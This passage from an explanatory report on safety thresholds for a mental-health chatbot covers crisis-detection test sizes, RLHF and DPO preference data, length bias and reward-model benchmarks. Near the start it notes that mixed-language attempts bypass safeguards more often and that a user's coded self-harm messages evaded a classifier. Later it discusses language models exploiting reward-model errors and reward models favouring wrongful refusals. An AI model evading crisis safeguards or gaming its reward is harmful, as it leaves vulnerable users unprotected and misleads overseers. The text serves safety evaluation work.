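Three features affect how easily the assistant could overlook a crisis:

- **Language.** The company plans for English, Spanish and a mixture of the two. Suhas and colleagues cite a study in which attempts to get past models' safeguards succeeded 9% of the time in English and 69% of the time in mixed languages.
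- **Directness.** Some people state their intentions plainly, and others only hint. One of Ash's users had a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm, and a separate safety classifier did not react when later messages used only the code.
- **Length.** OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be subtle and spread across messages. In OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, the company says it is working to keep its safeguards reliable in long conversations.

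Separating direct from indirect requests and short from long conversations gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 cells. The exposure-weighted limit on gaps still applies but is extremely strict. If the company reserves half its error budget for untested conditions, those conditions may account for at most 1 in 20,000 crisis conversations. An untested third language used by 1 in 1,000 people in crisis would be 20 times the limit.

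The assistant can usually recognise an unsupported language and pass the person to a human. It cannot exclude indirect requests, just as the car could not exclude half-hidden stop signs, so the company has to collect data on these requests.

By the formula used for stop signs, a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 test conversations without a failure. Applying the limit to each of the 12 cells would take about 360,000. If the company relied on an AI judge that noticed only four in five failures, the overall limit would take about 37,400 conversations.

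Current tests of real conversations are much smaller. In a random sample of 600 conversations with Ash, the chatbot provided crisis resources in all six that involved self-harm. Stamatis and colleagues report an upper limit of 0.5% on the failure rate, but they calculate it over all 600 conversations, most of which did not involve self-harm. For the six that did, the failure rate could still be as high as 39%. If 1% of conversations involve a crisis, the company would have to search about 3 million to collect 30,000 real examples.

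Simulated patients are a cheaper option. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) ran 369 sessions with 15 simulated patients. Even if all the sessions had been independent and gone well, they would have supported a limit no lower than about 0.8%. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) generated 157,054 conversation turns, so larger tests are possible. But conversations with the same simulated patient resemble one another. If 30,000 conversations came from 15 patients, and conversations with the same patient had a correlation of just 0.01, they would provide about as much information as 1,400 independent ones. The company would do better to create thousands of different patients, and to check them against real conversations, because simulated users can be unrealistically agreeable.

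The table shows how much of the stop-sign derivation carries over.

| Step | What carries over | What the company must find out |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable error rate | The calculation from failures per year to failures per conversation | How often a failure leads to harm |
| Relevance and cells | The search for features that affect errors or harm | How people reveal a crisis, and whether a data source affects unrelated behaviour |
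| Coverage | The exposure-weighted limit on gaps | How common each cell is among real users |
| Test counts | The sample-size formula | How independent the conversations are, and how many failures the judge misses |
| Training counts | Only the principle of measuring errors as the data changes | How both hazards respond to different amounts and mixtures of data |

To set the training counts, the company needs a dose-response experiment, named after drug trials that compare several doses. It could train versions of the assistant with 0, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 crisis examples, and combine each amount with three amounts of harmless requests that resemble them. Three training runs per mixture would make 45 runs. Each run should include all the other fine-tuning data planned for the product. The company should repeat some runs with twice as much ordinary data to find out whether the number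 or the percentage of crisis examples matters.

The company would then measure both hazards in every cell, along with behaviour on unrelated subjects. A good version would fail too rarely for a small test to distinguish it from a slightly worse one, so the company should compare mixtures on deliberately difficult conversations. It can save the 30,000 test conversations for the version it wants to release.

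Such experiments take little computing time on small models. Li and colleagues needed about one GPU-hour to fine-tune a model on 2,400 examples, so 45 runs of that size would take about two days on a single GPU. But the results may not apply to a larger model, since the effect that Betley and colleagues found was nearly absent in weaker models and strongest in GPT-4.1. The company would have to test the most promising mixtures again on the model it plans to release. It should also repeat the tests after any substantial change to the data, even if it has only added ordinary health questions with good answers.

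## Curating preference data for general-purpose models

A preference pair contains two answers to the same request and a record of which one a judge preferred, whereas a fine-tuning example gives a model one answer to imitate. The judges, called annotators, are usually paid people, though some developers use AI models. Pairs suit qualities that are easier to recognise than to describe, such as whether a reply to someone in crisis is kind as well as safe.

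### How pairs train a model

Most methods assume that every answer has a hidden score, its reward, and that annotators tend to choose the answer with the higher reward. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns two rewards into a probability:

chance that A beats B = e^(reward of A) ÷ (e^(reward of A) + e^(reward of B))

If A's reward is 1 higher than the alternative's, annotators should choose A 73% of the time, and if it is 2 higher, 88% of the time. These percentages depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to both doesn't change them.

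In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model, a separate network that scores answers, until the formula fits the recorded choices. The language model then writes new answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty, with a strength called β, keeps the model close to its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a reward model nor new answers. It trains the language model on the recorded pairs alone, and takes the reward of an answer to be:

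β × ln(chance that the trained model gives the answer ÷ chance that the starting model gives it)

With perfect learning, both methods would multiply an answer's starting probability by e^(reward ÷ β), then rescale the results to add up to 100%. A small β therefore turns a mild preference into near-certain behaviour. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range. If annotators choose A over B 60% of the time and the starting model gives each answer half the time, the trained model would give A 98% of the time at β = 0.1.

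### Relevance, completeness and balance in pairs

A preference pair is relevant if its request, answers and judge all suit the intended use. Answers written by a different model may not contain the mistakes that the model being trained makes. If a judge chose an answer because it was more polite, that choice is little evidence about whether a drug dose is safe.

Completeness in preference data applies to comparisons rather than single examples. The health assistant described earlier has 12 kinds of crisis conversation. In each pair, the safer answer may be longer, shorter or about equal in length, and it may sound more, less or equally confident. That makes 12 × 3 × 3 = 108 cells, and the number grows quickly as features are added, as it did for road signs.

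Balance covers both how the pairs are spread across these cells and whose judgements they record. According to *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen answers and less on the quality of the rejected ones. If both answers in a pair are dangerous, training on it teaches the model to give the less dangerous one.

### The coverage ratio

In research on preference learning, coverage does not mean the share of required cells that a dataset contains. It refers to a ratio, and a lower ratio is better:

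coverage ratio = the largest value, over all requests and answers, of (chance that the trained model gives the answer ÷ chance that the data source gives it)

If the source gives an answer once in 1,000 tries and the trained model gives it once in 10, the ratio for that answer is 100. If the source never gives it, the ratio is infinite.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses this ratio to explain why DPO needs broader data than RLHF. Suppose the health assistant's starting model replies to a certain message with a helpline number and a caring question (A) half the time, and with the number alone (B) the other half. It never gives dangerous advice (C). The developers draw their pairs from this model, so no pair contains C. Annotators prefer A to B 75% of the time, and β is 1.

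The ideal model would give A 75% of the time, B 25% and C never. But DPO trains the model only to make A three times as likely as B. A model that gives A, B and C 60%, 20% and 20% of the time fits the pairs equally well, and so does one that gives them 3%, 1% and 96%.

Song and colleagues prove the stronger result that some probability can shift to C even when DPO's implied rewards for A and B are each nearly right, not just right relative to each other. In their construction, an error of 0.05 in both rewards gives C about 5% of the probability at β = 1 and 39% at β = 0.1.

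RLHF avoids this leak because the model writes its own answers during training. If it starts to write C, which the starting model never gives, the penalty becomes infinite. The protection depends on the reward model's scores having an upper limit, which developers can impose by clipping them.

For both methods, Song and colleagues prove a guarantee of the same form:

shortfall from the ideal model ≤ a constant × coverage ratio × √(average squared error in the rewards)

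For DPO, the ratio has to be finite for every model that training could produce, while for RLHF it has to be reasonably small only for models that the penalty allows. If the ratio doubles, the average squared error must fall to a quarter to give the same guarantee.

The three-answer example is a worst case because it treats the answers as unrelated. In a real network, training on A and B also changes the chance of C, sometimes for the better. Song and colleagues give an example in which DPO could make the best answer more likely even though no pair contains it.

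They also propose a compromise called HyPO, which trains on the recorded pairs as DPO does but applies the penalty to new answers the model writes. These answers need no labels. When they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise posts, its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, was 50.5% with HyPO and 44.4% with DPO.

Later work by Kim and colleagues shows that when developers also collect new pairs, each round of training can improve coverage for the next, because the updated model gives good answers more often and the new pairs contain more of them. Leaving out constants, training on a fixed set requires C ÷ ε² pairs, where C is a related measure of coverage and ε is the permitted error. Collecting new pairs each round requires only the larger of R² ÷ ε² and C × ln(R ÷ ε), where R limits how far the ideal model can be from the starting one. With C = 1,000, R = 7 and ε = 0.1, a fixed set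 requires 100,000 pairs, while collecting new pairs each round requires about 4,900.

In their experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, three rounds of new pairs gave a length-adjusted win rate of 45.4%, compared with 41.3% for three passes over a fixed set. But a reward model labelled the new pairs, so if it underrates some danger, new rounds will teach the language model the same mistake. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) points out that collecting pairs repeatedly also costs more.

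In principle, a team could derive a limit on the coverage ratio from a hazard. When the starting model is the data source, the trained model's rate of dangerous answers is at most the starting model's rate multiplied by the coverage ratio. If the starting model fails in 1 in 50,000 crisis conversations and the tolerable rate is 1 in 10,000, a coverage ratio of at most 5 would keep the trained model within the tolerable rate.

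Real ratios are far too large for this. In Song and colleagues' summarisation experiment, the logarithm of the ratio averaged 69 after DPO and 49 after HyPO, so even after HyPO the largest ratio was at least e⁴⁹, or about 10²¹. Any particular long answer is extremely improbable, so a small change in style can make it vastly more probable without making it more dangerous.

For a related problem, *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a less strict measure, which is how often the ratio exceeds a chosen number rather than its largest value. The paper also notes that nobody can estimate this frequency in general, because it depends on the unknown probabilities behind the data. The ratio is therefore better for explaining failures than for setting a threshold. A team would learn more by measuring the rate of dangerous answers before and after training.

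### When the better answer is always longer

A dataset can contain every topic and still lack a comparison that matters. The table shows 10,000 illustrative pairs for the health assistant.

| | Annotators chose the longer answer | Annotators chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safer answer is longer (9,900 pairs) | 8,910 | 990 |
| Safer answer is shorter (100 pairs) | 20 | 80 |

A reward model that scored responses only on safety would match the annotators' choices on 8,990 pairs, and one that scored them only on length would match on 8,930. The difference is only 0.6 percentage points, so training would only weakly favour the safety model. If the dataset had 5,000 pairs in each row and the annotators had the same habits, the safety model would match their choices on 8,500 pairs and the length model on 5,500.

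This is the wolves-in-snow problem again, and collecting another 100,000 pairs in the same proportions would not solve it. Equal average lengths do not prove that the data is complete either. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, the chosen answers average 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, according to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026). The averages could be this close even if the chosen answer is nearly always longer on one topic and nearly always shorter on another.

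For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising US lawyers to compare answers to legal tasks that an AI model had written at three levels of quality. The better answer was longer in 99.3% of comparisons, so pairs in which the better answer was shorter were almost entirely missing. They then had the model rewrite the worse answers to be longer than the excellent ones, and asked lawyers to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again. The share who chose the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

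They separate the effect of length from everything else by assuming that the rewriting only reversed it:

- before: 50% + quality + length = 70.3%
- after: 50% + quality − length = 43.7%

Solving these gives 13.3 percentage points for length and 7.0 for everything else. The split is uncertain because only 12 lawyers took part and a longer answer may contain more useful analysis. Even so, the result suggests that preference data from expert annotators still needs pairs in which the better answer is shorter.

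Reward models can exaggerate such habits. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to change one feature at a time, such as length, jargon or vagueness. On average across five features, more of a feature correlated with slightly lower human preference (−0.12) but higher scores from a reward model (+0.36).

The language model then learns from those scores. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard training doubled a model's average answer from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (pieces of words). A method that rescales the reward for length kept the average at 1,178 and still raised the model's benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8.

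### Correcting for length

Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected the data instead. They took pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, added the feature to the rejected answer and trained reward models on the result. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, but by only 3.4 percentage points for length. It rose for flattery and for lists, where the original models had not favoured the feature more than people did. Every new pair has the feature in the rejected answer, so training on these pairs can overcorrect. A team would do better to fill both rows of the table.

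Selecting data can also undo a careful balance. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes a set of human preferences in which annotators had chosen the shorter answer in 40.3% of pairs. After an automatic method kept only the most valuable tenth of the data, the figure was 80.6%. A team should therefore count its cells again after every filtering step.

Penalising length directly may replace one problem with another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with a penalty on long answers. Its answers became shorter, but the model became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. When trained without the penalty, it kept its original confidence and accuracy. For someone asking about an overdose, a short, confident wrong answer could be worse than a long, cautious one.

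Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than shifted it. They prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish the two. The team has to examine answers from the newly trained model and measure several features besides the one it corrected.

No correction can determine how much length people ought to prefer. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) model each annotator as having a bias that adds to the reward of any answer with a chosen feature. They prove that differences between the annotators' biases can be inferred from the votes, but the average bias cannot. If all the annotators favour long answers, their votes could be the same as if long answers were really better. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) likewise notes that people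 often value detail, so the right correlation with length may not be zero.

### Who should judge

Adding more annotators does not cancel out a bias they share. Ferrara and colleagues showed this with simulated annotators who judged answers signed with different names. Between two equally good answers, these annotators would choose the favoured kind of name roughly 7 times in 10. After DPO on their preferences, a model that had used both kinds of name equally used the favoured kind 96% of the time. The researchers' correction removed 81% to 95% of that shift. With real annotators who favoured long answers, it removed about half of the extra length.

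The same amplification makes the mix of annotators important when groups disagree. Suppose one group prefers answer A to answer B 70% of the time and another prefers it 10% of the time. If the first group casts 90% of the votes, A wins 64% of them. At β = 0.1, a perfectly trained model that began equally likely to give either answer would then give A 99.7% of the time. If each group casts half the votes, A wins 40%, and the model would give A only 1.7% of the time. The model favors B once the second group casts more than a third of the votes.

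Real demographic groups disagree more on some tasks than on others. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared language models' content moderation judgements with those of ten demographic groups. On three of four datasets, the models agreed least with men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa and most with women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. On the fourth, the pattern varied between models.

By contrast, *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected about 23,000 judgements on how to act in everyday scenarios and found that choices were consistent across all the groups it recorded, though it recommends including a wider range of backgrounds in future studies. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found that the content of English and Spanish tweets affected their labels far more than the annotators' backgrounds did.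 A team should measure disagreement between groups on its own task before changing its mix of annotators, since the change will have little effect where the groups agree.

A hazard is a good reason to favour judges who can recognise a danger that others miss. Clinicians know which doses are dangerous, and people who have lived through a crisis may notice a hint that a paid annotator overlooks. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), clinical answers that won more comparisons tended to be longer and to score worse on safety-critical criteria. Collecting more votes of the same kind would only have made the team more confident in the wrong answers.

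The health assistant's developers could let clinicians reject any dangerous answer, then use everyone's votes to choose among the rest. Giving clinicians ten votes each would be a poor way to enforce a limit, because a large enough majority could outvote them. When rejecting answers, clinicians would need explicit safety criteria, since Yang and colleagues' results suggest that experts who simply pick a favourite may be responding to its length.

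Giving every vote equal weight is easier to defend when people disagree about tone, politics or taste, because no group has special knowledge of the right answer and a developer who chooses the weights can choose the result. Unequal weights also reduce the information the votes provide. If 900 votes come from one group and 100 from another, counting the groups equally makes the 1,000 votes about as informative as 360 equally weighted votes.

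But "equal" can mean one vote per annotator, per user or per country. One vote per annotator favours whoever the company happened to hire. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice of target for a biased feature a normative decision. Choosing what "equal" means is also a decision about values, which the votes cannot settle.

### Reward-model accuracy by category

Benchmarks test a reward model by checking whether it scores the answer known to be better above a worse one. The table shows two models' results on the safety tests in *RewardBench* (2024), where guessing would score 50%.

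| Safety test | LLaMA3-8B preference model | Mistral-7B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests it should refuse | 93.0% | 82.0% |
| Offensive requests it should refuse | 97.0% | 99.0% |
| Harmful requests in XSTest | 96.1% | 97.4% |
| Harmless requests in XSTest that look harmful | 96.4% | 86.4% |
| Questions in Do-Not-Answer | 62.5% | 61.8% |
| Average | 89.7% | 86.7% |

A team that required an average of 85% would accept both models, although they do little better than chance on Do-Not-Answer. The Mistral model is also much worse on harmless requests than on harmful ones in XSTest, so it could encourage wrongful refusals.

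*RM-Bench* (2024) tests chat, mathematics and code as well as safety. One leading model scored 95.7% on safety but 54.5% on code. It scored 46.6%, worse than guessing, on the hard pairs from all four subjects, in which style favours the wrong answer. A high safety score may therefore depend partly on the style of the test answers.

Newer tests have found more weaknesses in reward models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) requires a reward model to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tested reward models on altered inputs and found nearly all fragile on safety questions. For some models, the weaknesses it measured were several times as large on *RewardBench 2* as on *RM-Bench*.

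*RewardBench 2* weights its six subjects equally in the final score, a convention like equal class sizes. A model that scores 95% in five subjects and 50% in safety would average 87.5%, slightly more than a model that scores 87% in all six. A health company could instead weight each subject by exposure × severity, or set a separate minimum for each.

Even a high minimum would not show that the finished assistant is safe. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models, higher scores on the original *RewardBench* correlated with worse results after training. A benchmark uses a fixed set of answers, but a language model in training may produce new ones that the reward model overrates.

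### Which thresholds a hazard can set

Of the thresholds a team might want for preference data and the model it trains, a hazard can set only some today.

| Threshold | Can a hazard set it today? | Basis, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Test conversations for the finished model | Yes | The sample-size formula, about 30,000 for a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
| Share of real use that the tests may leave out | Yes | Exposure × severity weight |
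| Test pairs in which the safer answer is shorter | Partly | 299 pairs without an error support a limit of 1%, but nobody has derived the 1% |
| Minimum accuracy of the reward model | No | A measured link between ranking errors and harmful answers |
| Largest coverage ratio | Only in theory | A way to check it, and real ratios small enough to be useful |
| Training pairs in each cell | No | Experiments with different amounts and mixtures |
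| Each group's share of the votes | Rarely | A hazard can justify an expert veto, but the rest is a choice about fairness |

A company could begin to fill the gap for reward-model accuracy by training several reward models that make different numbers of mistakes on crisis pairs, using each to train a version of the assistant, and counting the harmful answers from each version. If ranking 1% of pairs wrongly led to 1 harmful answer in 2,000 conversations, and ranking 0.1% wrongly led to 1 in 20,000, the company would have grounds for setting a limit between those two error rates. It would have to repeat the experiment for a new language model, because training that model might exploit different mistakes in the same reward model.
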